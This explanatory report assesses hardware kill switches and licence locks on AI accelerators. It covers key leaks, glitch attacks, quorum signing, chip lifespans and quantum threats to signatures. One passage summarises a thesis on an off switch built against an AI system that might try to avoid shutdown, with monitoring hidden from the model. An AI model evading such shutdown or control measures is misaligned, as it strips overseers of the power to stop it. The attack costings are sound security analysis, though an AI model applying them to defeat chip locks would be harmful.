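Nobody can patch a mistake in fixed circuits. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* concludes that, without a major effort, security mechanisms on AI chips will probably have exploitable design flaws that nobody can repair. It estimates that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion. Testing can't fully remove this risk because, as *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out, physical defenses are much harder to verify mathematically than other parts of such a system.

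The number of chips an attacker needs also depends on what the attacker wants to do. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that breaking rules on training would take many unlocked chips, but a few could be enough to run or fine-tune a forbidden model. The shipment that disappeared from Oakland was worth $11.4 million. At $30,000 per chip, that is fewer than 400 chips, far below the 10,000 in Petrie's security goal, though the thieves would still face the cost of unlocking each one.

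### An off signal and a secret on the chip

*Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), a Princeton senior thesis, takes the opposite approach, in which the chip works normally until an outside monitor sends a signal to disable it or slow it down. The signal is a 64-byte message, which the chip authenticates with a stored secret key and a counter that blocks repeated messages. Forzani wrote and tested the circuit design for two small GPUs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. Authentication took about 1,376 clock cycles, which is under a microsecond at 1.5 GHz, and the circuit would take up less than a millionth of a GPU's area.

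The thesis is mainly about an AI system that might try to avoid being shut down. The switch therefore monitors data on its way to memory, where neither the operating system nor the model can detect the monitoring. Forzani also tried hiding the signal in ordinary-looking sentences, but found that statistical analysis could detect them.

This arrangement has two weaknesses a thief could exploit that Petrie's doesn't. The thief can block the signal, and the key on the chip is worth extracting because anyone who has it can produce valid signals. If a manufacturer put the same key in every chip, someone who took one apart could shut down other people's chips. Using a public key would avoid this but require a larger circuit.

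*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026), a follow-up paper from a Princeton group, examines slowing chips down instead of stopping them. The group simulated an NVIDIA A100 and found that restricting parts of its memory system to an eighth of their normal capacity or speed could cut performance by up to 80%. They describe shutting down the whole chip as a single point of failure. They allow for attackers who physically have the chip but assume these attackers can't alter its circuits, so the paper doesn't add evidence on whether a lock would survive tampering.

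### The three cases again

A license requirement would hinder thieves much more than a model check would. Under Petrie's 2025 design, accelerators taken from a truck or a data center would have no allowance, even if the thief also took signed models from nearby disks. Under the firmware design, they would run until the stored licenses ran out. In both cases the issuer has to hear about the theft and refuse new licenses for those chips, which is easier if the licenses contain chip IDs. The lock would deter theft only if buyers knew about it, because a thief could still make money by selling unusable chips to an unsuspecting buyer.

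Licensing is less effective against diverted chips. In the Malaysian case that CNAS described, the smuggler could have forwarded the shell company's licenses to China, because a license is only data and works wherever the chip is. But if an inspector later finds that chips are missing, Petrie notes, the regulator can stop issuing licenses for them, and the chips will stop working once they use up their existing licenses.

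Issuers could also check a chip's location before each renewal. O'Gara and colleagues describe a method in which servers at known places send the chip a challenge and time its reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,500 km away. A reply that fast to a server in Kuala Lumpur would rule out mainland China. However, the chip has to sign its reply with its own private key, or another device could answer in its place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise warns that basic serial numbers won't be secure against an adversary.

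The location check therefore puts a secret back on the chip. An owner who managed to read it could have a decoy in Malaysia answer for a chip in China. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying GPUs by physical differences between them instead of by stored keys. The method recognized GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

For salvaged chips, a lot depends on whether the issuer still exists. A chip that checks only models doesn't need the issuer, because it will run any model the issuer ever signed, and old signed copies may be easy to find. A chip with Petrie's firmware design could use any leftover licenses that name it. Once those ran out, the salvager would need a flaw in the firmware, and ten years of published research might well include one.

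With the 2025 design, a chip whose issuer has closed can't get a license, because nobody can sign its new nonces. The chip is then useless to a criminal and to a school or laboratory that bought it legally. For this reason, Petrie treats the destruction of the issuer's keys as an attack and recommends backups in several places. The issuer can't sign licenses in advance, since the nonces don't exist yet. To keep the chips usable after it closed, it would have to pass the private key to a successor or publish it. Publishing it would let anyone unlock every chip with the matching public key, including the stolen ones.

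## What happens if the private key gets out?

Anyone with a copy of the private key could approve any model or issue any license for any chip with the matching public key. The limits described above wouldn't prevent this. A nonce stops a thief from reusing an old license, but someone with the private key can sign a new license for the new nonce. They can also put any chip ID or expiry date in the license.

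Physical attacks take work on every chip. At $1,000 per edit, unlocking 400 stolen accelerators with 10,000 locks each would cost up to $4 billion. With a leaked key, the thief could sign licenses for them instead. If every lock needed a new license twice a day, for example, that would take 8 million signatures a day. At 9 milliseconds each, the speed Gan and Ghodsi measured, one GPU could make a day's signatures in 20 hours. The key is a few hundred bytes long, so the thief could also sell it or post it online, and then every other thief could unlock stolen chips too.

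The thousands of security blocks in Petrie's design don't protect against a leaked private key, because they all contain the same public key. Adding some blocks that each share a secret with the issuer would help, but only if the leak didn't also expose the issuer's list of those secrets.

The issuer might never find out that its key was stolen. Copying a key leaves the original in place, and a signature made with the copy is as valid as the issuer's own. An issuer that logged its signatures could recognize a forged license if it saw one, but a thief would have no reason to send forged licenses to the issuer.

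A private key can go unnoticed even after it is published. *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025) describes a private key that was in a public GitHub repository from January to June 2023. It was a test key labeled "DO NOT TRUST", but several computer makers had shipped products that relied on it. Matrosov and Pagani's firmware security company, Binarly, connected the leaked key to those products only in 2024.

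### Copied, destroyed or misused

If the issuer instead loses its only copy of the key in a fire or an attack, chips that need licenses will stop working, and chips that check only models will never be able to run a new one. Backups protect against this, but each backup is another copy that someone could steal.

The holder could also misuse the key by refusing licenses to lawful users. Those users' chips would stop working, as if the key no longer existed, and only the holder could restore them. Other customers' chips would keep working.

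Sony's treatment of PlayStation 3 owners is a mild example. The console originally let them install the Linux operating system. In 2010, after the hacker George Hotz claimed to have broken its security, Sony released an update that removed this feature from consoles people already owned. BBC News' *iPhone hacker publishes secret Sony PlayStation 3 key* quotes a member of the hacking group fail0verflow, who said the group attacked the console because Sony had removed the feature.

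The group's own slides, *Console Hacking 2010* (bushing, marcan and colleagues, 2010), make the same point with dates for about a dozen consoles and other devices, most of which hackers broke within a year. The PlayStation 3 lasted four years, but only 12 months after Sony began closing it to Linux. Hackers have an interest in presenting their work this way, and one console doesn't prove much. Still, an issuer that shut out many lawful users would give skilled people a reason to attack its key.

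### The Boot Guard leaks

The closest precedent for a leaked accelerator key involves Intel Boot Guard, which uses two key pairs to check a computer's firmware at start-up. The computer's manufacturer permanently stores a hash of the first public key in fuses in the chipset, the chips that connect the processor to the rest of the machine. The first private key signs a file called the Key Manifest, which contains a hash of the second public key. The second private key signs another file, which contains a hash of the first part of the firmware.

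If the second key leaks, the manufacturer can replace it by signing a new Key Manifest. The manufacturer can't replace a leaked first key this way, because nobody can change the hash in the fuses.

In spring 2023 a ransomware group called Money Message broke into the computer maker MSI and published 1.5 TB of its files after MSI refused to pay. Binarly's *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023) reports that the files included private keys for signing the firmware of 57 products, and both levels of Boot Guard keys for 166 products. Early coverage, such as Dark Reading's *Leak of Intel Boot Guard Keys Could Have Security Repercussions for Years*, puts the Boot Guard count at 116, as do Matrosov and Pagani, who trace all 116 to four keys. Both counts are of product models, so the number of affected computers is much larger.

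According to Binarly (2023), researchers used the leaked keys to sign altered firmware and installed it on an MSI device. Richard Hughes, who develops firmware tools for Linux, wrote on GNOME Blogs that there was "basically no firmware security on most modern MSI hardware now". Binarly also checked the firmware on MSI's website and found that nobody had added malicious code to it. The documented harm is therefore the loss of protection, rather than widespread criminal use of the keys.

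An earlier leak spread further than first thought. In October 2022, someone posted firmware source code for Lenovo computers with Intel's Alder Lake processors on GitHub, along with Boot Guard private keys. Alder Lake had been on sale for only 11 months, based on dates in The FPS Review. Binarly's *Leaked Intel Boot Guard Keys* (2022) called Boot Guard "compromised forever" on the four affected product lines. But Binarly found no products on sale that used the keys and concluded that the keys were probably for testing.

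By July 2023 Binarly had found the keys in Intel and Supermicro devices. Matrosov and Pagani later counted 47 products from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel affected by this leak, which also included a key for sensor firmware.

Competing companies had the same key, even though each is supposed to generate its own. Intel said some manufacturers had used example keys from its reference code in real products. In *Chips & Salsa Episode 59*, Intel's product security team, posting as IPAS_Security, added that to its knowledge no Intel production key had leaked. Intel keeps those keys in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that make signatures without releasing the key. Binarly replied that good instructions aren't enough if nobody checks the finished products, and that most of the signing tools read the private key from an ordinary file.

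Supermicro said the MSI breach didn't affect its products, according to PC Gamer's *Intel Boot Guard private keys have reportedly leaked*. That fits Matrosov and Pagani's account, which lists Supermicro under the 2022 leak.

Devices with leaked keys were still receiving new firmware signed with those keys in 2025, because the manufacturers couldn't change the fuses. CERT Coordination Center's *Clevo UEFI firmware embedded BootGuard keys compromising Clevo's implementation of BootGuard* (2025) describes a new leak that year, in which the laptop maker Clevo included its private keys in software it published. Binarly found the keys in use in 15 firmware files for Gigabyte devices. Clevo reportedly withdrew the software, but as of October 2025 it had announced no fix.

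These cases are better evidence of what a leak can do than of how likely one is. Many companies had Boot Guard keys, and some left them in source code or update packages. The issuer of a kill switch could guard its key much more carefully.

If the key leaked, the consequences would probably be worse than for Boot Guard. Most computer owners want the firmware check to work, so an attacker with the key still needs some way into their machines. A thief with a stolen accelerator already has the machine and wants to defeat the check.

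Using several keys would limit the damage. Matrosov and Pagani note that a few keys are easier to protect than many, but that each one affects more devices if it leaks. An issuer could divide a million chips among 100 keys, so that one stolen key would unlock only 10,000 chips. But the issuer would have to store the keys in separate places, because one break-in can expose many keys. MSI lost four Boot Guard keys and 27 firmware signing keys in the same break-in.

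### Breaks without a stolen private key

The PlayStation 3 contained only Sony's public key, as a kill switch chip would. A member of the hacking group fail0verflow told BBC News that a private key like Sony's usually stays in a vault at headquarters. Hackers could calculate Sony's private key from its signatures, without access to the vault.

The console's signature scheme needs a new random number for every signature, but Sony's signing software used the same number each time. Each signature gives an attacker one equation with two unknowns, the private key and the random number. Normally each new signature adds another unknown, so there are never enough equations to solve for the key. Because Sony reused the number, two signatures gave two equations with the same two unknowns, and an attacker could find the private key with simple algebra.

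The group presented this in December 2010 without publishing any keys. Hotz then used a similar technique to get the console's master key and posted it online. Anyone could now sign software that the console would accept, and the fail0verflow member said that only new hardware could fix it.

An issuer can avoid this mistake by using RSA signatures, like the one in the four-weight example, which don't depend on keeping a random number secret. But a kill switch issuer might have to hand out enormous numbers of signatures, and a flaw in its signing software could reveal the key even if the key itself never left a vault.

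AMD's processors had the opposite problem, a weak signature check despite sound signing. The check protects microcode, the low-level instructions that control how a processor carries out each operation. In September 2024, researchers at Google told AMD they could get its processors to accept microcode that AMD hadn't signed.

*AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) quotes the researchers' explanation of the flaw. AMD's signature check used CMAC, a function designed for a different purpose, in place of a proper hash function. Anyone who knows the secret number CMAC uses can produce two files that give the same result. Every processor that performs the check needs that number, so extracting it from one chip breaks the check on all the chips that share it. AMD had also taken the number from an example in a US government publication, so it was already public.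 AMD used the same number from its first Zen processors until at least the fourth generation.

Without AMD's private key, the researchers made new public keys with the same hash as AMD's real one, and the processors accepted them. The toy hash in the four-weight example has the same defect. If a chip stores only a hash of the public key, its security depends on the hash function as well as on keeping the private key secret. A failure of the hash function is as bad as a stolen key, and the damage spreads as easily.

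AMD replaced the faulty function with an update. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) explains that the flaw affects processors up to the fifth Zen generation and that a complete fix requires new firmware from the computer's manufacturer. The firmware protects owners who install it, but a thief wouldn't install it.

The keys that reportedly leaked from Sony's PlayStation 5 were secrets stored on the chip. IBTimes UK's *PS5 Jailbreak Now Possible After ROM Keys Leak* dates the first discussion of the keys to late on December 31, 2025. Tom's Hardware's *PlayStation 5 ROM keys leaked* calls the leak alleged and notes that Sony hadn't commented. If the keys are genuine, hackers can decrypt and study the software that starts the console, but they would still have to get past other protections to run their own software. Sony can't change the keys in consoles it has already sold.

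A burned-in public key can't leak in this way. The case is more relevant to designs that put a shared secret on every chip, which a manufacturer might do to implement Forzani's off signal.

### The Xbox One

Microsoft's Xbox One is a useful test of whether the private key is the weakest point. The console went on sale in 2013, and no one publicly broke its start-up check for about 12 years. According to RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the summary of a conference talk, Microsoft had designed every layer of software except the permanent boot ROM so that a break in one version wouldn't carry over to later ones.

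Markus Gaasedelen broke the Xbox One's boot ROM with two brief, precisely timed drops in the chip's voltage. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* explains that the first made the chip skip a step that protects its memory, and the second made it run the attacker's code. The chip was supposed to check two kinds of signature, but the attack succeeded before the chip checked either. Schneier (2026) reports in *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* that the attacker can run unsigned software at every level and that Microsoft can't patch the flaw.

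There is no sign that Microsoft's private key ever leaked, so the chip was the weaker point. But the attack has to succeed separately on each console. It needs two voltage drops, each of which works about 1% of the time, so both work in about one of every 10,000 attempts. Finding the right timing takes millions of trial runs. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* calls the method impractical for widespread use and says it works only on the original model.

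The attack might be practical for accelerators, which are worth far more than old consoles. Suppose a thief already knew the right timing for a chip with a single check, had the same odds of success, and could make one attempt per second. Each chip would take just under three hours on average, so with ten sets of equipment the thief could unlock 400 chips in about five days. The attack would have to succeed again after every restart, but a server can run for months without one. TechSpot mentions speculation that someone could turn the Xbox method into a small add-on device, which would reduce the effort further.

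Petrie designed the thousands of separate blocks to prevent this. If this physical protection worked as intended, the private key would again be the weakest point, and it would be more valuable to steal because attackers would have fewer other methods.

### Time to failure

The table counts from when the first affected product went on sale to when the failure became public.

| Case | What failed | On sale | Public | Time |
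|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boot Guard, Lenovo-related leak | Private keys published | November 2021 | October 2022 | 11 months |
| Boot Guard, MSI leak | Private keys stolen and published | 2020 to 2022, depending on the processor | May 2023 | 7 months to almost 3 years |
| PlayStation 3 | Signing software gave away the private key | November 2006 | December 2010 | 4 years |
| PlayStation 5 | Secrets on the chip (reported) | November 2020 | December 2025 | 5 years |
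| AMD Zen processors | Weak hash function | 2017 | February 2025 | Almost 8 years |
| Xbox One | Boot ROM, through voltage glitches | 2013 | 2026 | 12 years |

Only the Xbox One lasted the ten years a kill switch might need. However, the table lists only products whose security failed, so it can't show how often keys leak. Intel's own production keys, for example, have no row because as far as Intel knows they are still secret.

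The times may also be too long. AMD's flaw had existed since the first Zen processor, and someone else could have found it years before Google's researchers did. If a thief copied a private key and used it quietly, the theft wouldn't appear in the table.

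## Can a private key be kept secret for ten years?

Ten years is a rough guess at how long the private key must stay secret. With mask ROM, the issuer must make the key pair before engineers finish the chip's layout. The private key must then stay secret before the chip goes on sale, throughout its production, and until the last chips made are no longer worth stealing.

### From final design to the last working chip

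For NVIDIA's Rubin generation, the first wait, from sending designs to the factory to volume production, was about a year. The company had sent the designs of six Rubin chips to the factory by August 2025, according to TrendForce's *Jensen Huang Visits Taiwan as Rubin Trial Production Nears* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia delivers first Vera Rubin AI GPU samples to customers* reports that customers received samples in February 2026, with production shipments due in the second half of the year. At the end of May, NVIDIA (2026) announced that Rubin was ramping up to full production.

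An AI chip can stay in production for years. NVIDIA released its A100 accelerator in 2020. A notice from the computer maker One Stop Systems, *NVIDIA HGX A100 4-GPU 80GB, NVIDIA PCIe A100 80GB CoWoS HBM2*, gives April 2024 as the last date for orders and December 2024 for the last shipments, about four and a half years after launch.

People disagree most about how long a chip lasts. BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* cites an anonymous Google architect who estimated one to three years under heavy use. Notebookcheck, drawing on Reuters, gives two to five years and describes a repair trade that keeps banned A100s and H100s running in China.

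Other evidence suggests that AI chips stay in use longer. The blogger Sean Goedecke notes that in February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said it had never retired an A100 server. Fortune (2025) quotes analysts who say Google still runs its own accelerators at full utilization after seven or eight years. In October 2026 NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's GPUs now last eight years or more, up from about four, according to *Nvidia* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT.

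These claims come from companies that sell or rent out the hardware. A contract is better evidence, because a customer has agreed to pay. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reports that CoreWeave, which rents out accelerators, has a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after the chip's launch. According to the article, many older data centers can't power or cool the newest equipment, so their owners have little reason to remove the A100s.

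Depreciation schedules are a poor guide to how long a chip will work, because a chip can keep running after its book value reaches zero. Amazon (2026) spreads the cost of its servers over five to six years. In 2025 it cut the period from six years to five for some of them, citing the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI (quoted in Hudson Labs, *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*). In *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, Rajgopal (2026) distinguishes between a chip's original cost, the income it earns its owner and its resale value, and warns that the market for used AI chips is thin.

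Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that this market can keep chips in use for five or six years. Newer chips do more work for the same electricity, so an old one can become too expensive to run even if it still works. The article reports that H100 rental prices had fallen from more than $8 an hour to about $2.10 by December 2025, which was little more than the running cost.

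Rents then rose. By October 2026 the H100 cost 35% more to rent than in January according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, or 54% more according to *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), also on iXBT. Both cite the same data company, and both report that even the A100's rent had risen. The iXBT article adds that buyers still want the V100, which is almost ten years old, to run medium-sized language models.

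A buyer who can't legally get new chips also has more reason to keep old ones. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reports that black-market A100 servers were selling for up to $82,000 in China in June 2026.

Suppose a chip takes one year from final design to sale and stays in production for four and a half years with the same key.

| Service life of the last chips | Source of that figure | How long the key must stay secret |
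|---|---|---|
| 3 years | Top of the anonymous architect's range for heavy use | 8.5 years |
| 6 years | Amazon's longer accounting period | 11.5 years |
| 8 years | Huang's estimate | 13.5 years |

A key in mask ROM would need to stay secret for somewhat longer than ten years, even ignoring chips that someone salvages later. Ten years would be enough if the manufacturer wrote the key into fuses at the factory and switched to a new key every year. Each key would then have to stay secret for one year of production plus the chips' service life, or four to nine years in total.

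How long the key must stay secret also depends on what the lock is meant to prevent. Epoch AI, a research group, measured how long after a chip design's release developers were still using it to train models that ranked among the ten largest at publication. For five designs from the V100 onward, the median was 3.9 years. If the issuer cared only about training runs of that size, keeping the key secret for about five years from final design might be enough, but old chips can run finished models for much longer.

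### Small yearly risks

If a key has a 1% chance of leaking each year, it has a 99% chance of staying secret for one year and about a 90% chance (0.99^10) of staying secret for ten. The table shows the chance of a leak over longer periods, assuming the yearly risk stays the same.

| Yearly risk | 5 years | 10 years | 13.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 13% |
| 3% | 14% | 26% | 34% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 50% |

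To keep the ten-year risk down to 1%, the issuer would need a yearly risk of about one in a thousand.

Nobody knows how often well-guarded private keys leak, and one key's clean record is weak evidence that the risk is low. A key with a 5% yearly risk of leaking still has a 60% chance of lasting ten years. To show with 95% confidence that the yearly risk is below 1%, an issuer would need about 300 years of combined experience without a known leak, such as 30 similar keys kept for ten years each, and some leaks could still have gone unnoticed.

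### One key per batch

Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips. Suppose an issuer divides a million chips evenly among ten keys, and each key independently has a 1% yearly risk of leaking. The chance that all ten stay secret for ten years is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37%. The chance of at least one leak is therefore about 63%, but each leaked key would unlock only 100,000 chips.

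With ten keys, the average loss is the same as with one, about 10% of the chips, because each chip still depends on a single key with the same risk. But the chance of losing control of every chip falls from 10% to almost zero, unless one break-in exposes all the keys. The chance of losing two or more batches is about 25%.

An issuer that mainly fears a huge secret data center would probably prefer ten keys. A single key might be better for an issuer that fears small groups running a forbidden model, since even 100,000 unlocked chips are more than such a group needs. Buyers could also look for chips from the compromised batch, which would presumably sell for more than locked ones. A stolen shipment might well come from one batch, so a leaked key would tend to unlock all of it or none.

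Batch keys fit awkwardly with Petrie's preference for mask ROM, because each one would need new masks.

### How often the issuer uses the key

A key that signs models might rarely be used. If the issuer approved only the main models of a few leading companies, it might sign a dozen files a year. It could keep the key on a device with no network connection, locked in a safe between uses.

A key that signs licenses would be used much more often. The 3.65 trillion licenses in Petrie's example would require about 23,000 signatures a second for five years. About 210 GPUs could keep up, at 9 milliseconds per signature. The harder problem is keeping the key secret, because a system that takes requests from the internet would need access to it day and night, and the requests would arrive too fast for anyone to read them before approving them.

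The issuer could put requests in a Merkle tree, which would let one signature cover all of them. It would collect a billion nonces twice a day, one from each of the 1,000 blocks on a million chips, and sign only the root of the tree. Each block would receive that signature and the 30 hashes (960 bytes) that connect its own nonce to the root. This would reduce the number of signatures from 3.65 trillion to 3,650.

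Signing in rounds would cause delays as well as add hashing to each block. A chip that lost power just after one round would wait almost 12 hours for the next. Hourly rounds would shorten the wait but require 24 signatures a day. Staff could keep the key disconnected and carry each root to it by hand, but they would still be approving up to a billion requests they hadn't read. If an attacker slipped in requests from stolen chips, the signature would cover those too.

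Longer licenses would also reduce the signing load, but a thief who took a running server without cutting its power could use it for longer. Another option is to keep the private key that matches the burned-in public key offline and use it to approve a second key, which signs the licenses.

### Hardware security modules and key ceremonies

A hardware security module creates the private key internally. Other computers send it a hash and get back only a signature, so an intruder who controls those computers can't simply copy the key, as someone could with the ordinary key files behind some of the Boot Guard leaks. Many modules also erase their keys if they detect that someone is opening the case.

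However, any software with permission to use the module can get it to sign anything, legitimate or not, unless the issuer adds limits or requires a person's approval. Modules can also have flaws. In 2019, researchers at Ledger, which makes cryptocurrency wallets, showed they could take over one widely used model through its network connection and extract all its keys.

Organizations usually create their most important keys in a key ceremony, a scripted procedure in front of witnesses. Staff bring an unused module into a secure room, check that nobody has tampered with it, generate the key, make encrypted backups and record the public key. If someone replaced the public key on its way to the chip designers, the factory would build the attacker's key into every chip. The issuer should therefore check the public key again in the final layout and in finished chips.

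The best-known ceremonies protect the key at the top of the internet's domain name system, the directory that turns website names into network addresses. ICANN, which manages the system, holds these ceremonies about four times a year at two sites in the United States and broadcasts them online. At least three of each site's seven trusted volunteers must bring the smart cards that activate the module. The first key was in use from July 2010 to October 2018 with no known leak. This record is encouraging, but it covers only one key over eight years, and the module signed only a small batch of data at each ceremony.

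The modules may not last as long as the chips. In 2023 ICANN's supplier stopped making the model ICANN used. ICANN abandoned a replacement key it had just created, and made another in a different company's module the next year. A kill switch issuer couldn't make a new key for chips it had already sold, so it would need a way to move the old key safely to new equipment, perhaps more than once in 13 years.

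### Splitting the key

Petrie's main protection against theft is quorum signing, in which several independent parties must cooperate to make a signature. The toy RSA key from the four-weight example shows how they can do this without assembling the key. Suppose one holder has 2 and another has 5, which add up to the private key, 7. The hash was 4, so the first holder calculates 4² = 16. The second calculates 4⁵ = 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 33. Multiplying 16 by 1 gives 16, the same signature as before. Neither holder has seen the other's number, and no computer has held the 7.

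If both holders are necessary, losing either number destroys the key. A three-of-five system avoids this by giving each of five holders one point on a parabola, called a share. The private key is the height at which the parabola crosses the vertical axis. Three points are enough to determine the parabola, but infinitely many parabolas pass through any two. Any three holders can therefore sign, so the key remains usable if two shares are lost, and a thief who steals two cannot work it out.

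The holders can also refresh their shares. In the two-holder example, they could change 2 and 5 to 4 and 3, which still add up to 7. A thief who stole the 2 last year and steals the 3 this year gets 5, which is useless. The private key hasn't changed, so the burned-in public key still matches it and no chip needs an update. Refreshing works only if the holders delete their old shares, including those in backups, and it can't help once a thief has enough shares from the same period.

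Suppose each of five shares has a 5% chance of being stolen each year, independently of the others. If the holders refresh the shares yearly, a thief must steal three in the same year. The chance of that is about 0.12% per year, or roughly 1% over ten years. If the holders never refresh them, each share has a 40% chance of being stolen over the decade, and the chance that a thief collects at least three is 32%.

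| Arrangement | 10 years | 13.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| One key, 5% yearly risk | 40% | 50% |
| Three of five shares, never refreshed | 32% | 50% |
| Three of five shares, refreshed yearly | 1.2% | 1.6% |

Without refreshing, splitting the key reduces the risk of compromise only slightly over ten years and not at all over 13.5 years. Over longer periods, it increases the risk, because a thief is more likely than not to have any given share. With monthly refreshing, the ten-year risk would fall to about 1 in 11,000.

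Those low numbers depend on the thefts being independent, which they often wouldn't be. The five holders might use the same signing software or the same brand of module, or hire the same maintenance contractor. If there is a 1% chance each year that one such weakness exposes all five shares at once, the ten-year risk with yearly refreshing rises from about 1% to 11%, and refreshing more often barely reduces it. To make the risks more independent, the holders would need separate staff and buildings, and software written by different teams.

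If one computer creates the key and then splits it into shares, anyone who has compromised that computer can copy the whole key. The holders can avoid this by generating their shares jointly, so that the complete key never exists in one place.

### Break-ins at guarded signing systems

Several attackers have obtained false signatures without stealing a key. In September 2012 Adobe announced that intruders had used its signing system to sign two malicious programs. Adobe kept the private key in a hardware security module and said nobody had extracted it. The intruders had taken over a server allowed to request signatures. A year earlier, someone had broken into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued security certificates for websites, and created more than 500 false ones. DigiNotar also used hardware security modules, but its keys were active when the intruder reached the servers. Someone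 then used a false Google certificate to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, mostly in Iran.

For a license key, an attack of this kind would do limited damage, because the issuer could shut the intruder out and the false licenses would expire within days. A false signature on a model would be worse because it would never expire.

In 2023, Microsoft discovered that hackers linked to China had used one of its signing keys to get into email accounts at 22 organizations, including the US State and Commerce departments. The key dated from 2016, and Microsoft had stopped replacing such keys in 2021, after a replacement caused an outage. A US government review board reported in 2024 that Microsoft still didn't know how or when the hackers had obtained the key. The State Department noticed the intrusion first, because its logs showed unusual access to email.

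Thieves have also beaten quorums. In March 2022, North Korean hackers took about $600 million in cryptocurrency from Ronin, a network built for an online game, where any five of nine keys could approve a withdrawal. One company, Sky Mavis, ran four of the nine and still had access to a fifth because nobody had canceled a temporary arrangement from the previous year. The hackers therefore needed to break into only one company. Ronin took six days to notice the theft.

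In February 2025 North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, without taking any of its keys. Several people had to approve each transfer, but they all used the same web page to see what they were signing. The hackers altered the page to show a routine transfer, and the signers approved the theft. Five license issuers who relied on one program to show them each batch of requests would have the same weakness.

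## Could the signature scheme be broken within the chip's life?

An attacker who can calculate a private key doesn't need to steal it. In the four-weight example, the chip holds the numbers 3 and 33. The factors of 33 are 3 and 11, and subtracting one from each and multiplying the results gives 20. The private key is 7, because 3 × 7 = 21, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20. Vaults and quorums can't prevent this, because the calculation starts from the public key, which anyone can read.

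For a real key, the arithmetic is just as easy once someone has the two factors. Finding the factors is hard, but it gets easier as computers and factoring methods improve, while a burned-in key stays the same length.

### The Texas Instruments calculators

Texas Instruments used 512-bit RSA keys to control which operating systems its graphing calculators would accept. In July 2009 a hobbyist, Benjamin Moody, published the factors of the key for the TI-83 Plus series. The calculation took 73 days on one dual-core computer running free software. Owners could then sign their own operating systems, and calculators already sold continued to accept signatures made with the old key.

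The TI-83 Plus's 512-bit signing key was weak from the start. In 1999, the year the calculator went on sale, academic researchers factored a 512-bit number using hundreds of computers and a Cray supercomputer, and by 2009 one person could do it at home.

RSA keys of current size have far more margin against ordinary computers. According to The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*, an Anthropic engineer used the company's Claude model in September 2026 to help break an 896-bit RSA challenge, which took about ten days and thousands of powerful chips. Going from 512 bits to 896 in 27 years is a gain of about 14 bits a year. At that pace, reaching 2,048 bits would take another 80 years. This extrapolation assumes that nobody finds a fundamentally better method, and one already exists for quantum computers.

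### One run on a quantum computer

The method is Shor's algorithm, published in 1994. As a small example, dividing successive powers of 5 by 33 leaves remainders of 5, 25, 26, 31, 23, 16, 14, 4, 20 and 1, which then repeat. The fifth remainder, halfway through this cycle of ten, is 23. Its neighbors, 22 and 24, share the factors 11 and 3 with 33, and anyone who knows these factors can compute the private key. With a real key, the cycle is far too long for any ordinary computer to step through, but a large quantum computer could find its length without doing so. A related version breaks elliptic-curve signatures, which Petrie's main design uses because the circuit that checks them is small.

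Nobody has a machine that can do this yet. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) puts current hardware at roughly 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits. Qubits make frequent errors, so a long calculation needs many physical qubits to form each reliable "logical" qubit. Experimenters have demonstrated about a hundred logical qubits at most.

But the estimated requirements have fallen quickly. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues, 2026) collects several of the estimates below. The two for "cat qubits" come from *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026).

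| Published | Key | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,048-bit RSA | 20 million | 8 hours |
| 2025 | 2,048-bit RSA | 900,000 | Under a week |
| March 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | Under 500,000 | Minutes |
| October 2026 (cat qubits) | 2,048-bit RSA | 23,000 | 3 days |
| October 2026 (cat qubits) | 256-bit elliptic curve | 30,000 | 1 hour |

A cat qubit is a superconducting circuit that suppresses one of the two main kinds of error. Pappalardo and colleagues assume about 100 years between errors of that kind, which they acknowledge is far beyond anything measured. Most of them work at Alice & Bob, which develops these qubits. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that half a million conventional qubits are probably easier to build than fewer, more exotic ones.

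AI is also speeding up the theoretical work. In November 2026, Li, Wang and colleagues used a language model to redesign the factoring calculation and cut the number of its most resource-intensive operations by up to 78.6% (*Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis*).

A longer RSA key would help only a little. Żarski and colleagues list 1,399 logical qubits to break a 2,048-bit key and 2,043 to break a 3,072-bit one.

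The first such machines will presumably belong to governments and large companies, so cargo thieves would gain nothing until someone leaked a private key. A government that had acquired diverted chips is a more likely attacker. It would need only one successful calculation per public key to unlock every chip with that key. Dividing the chips among 100 RSA keys could delay it by up to two years if each key took a week to break. With elliptic-curve keys, at a few minutes each, the delay would be less than a day.

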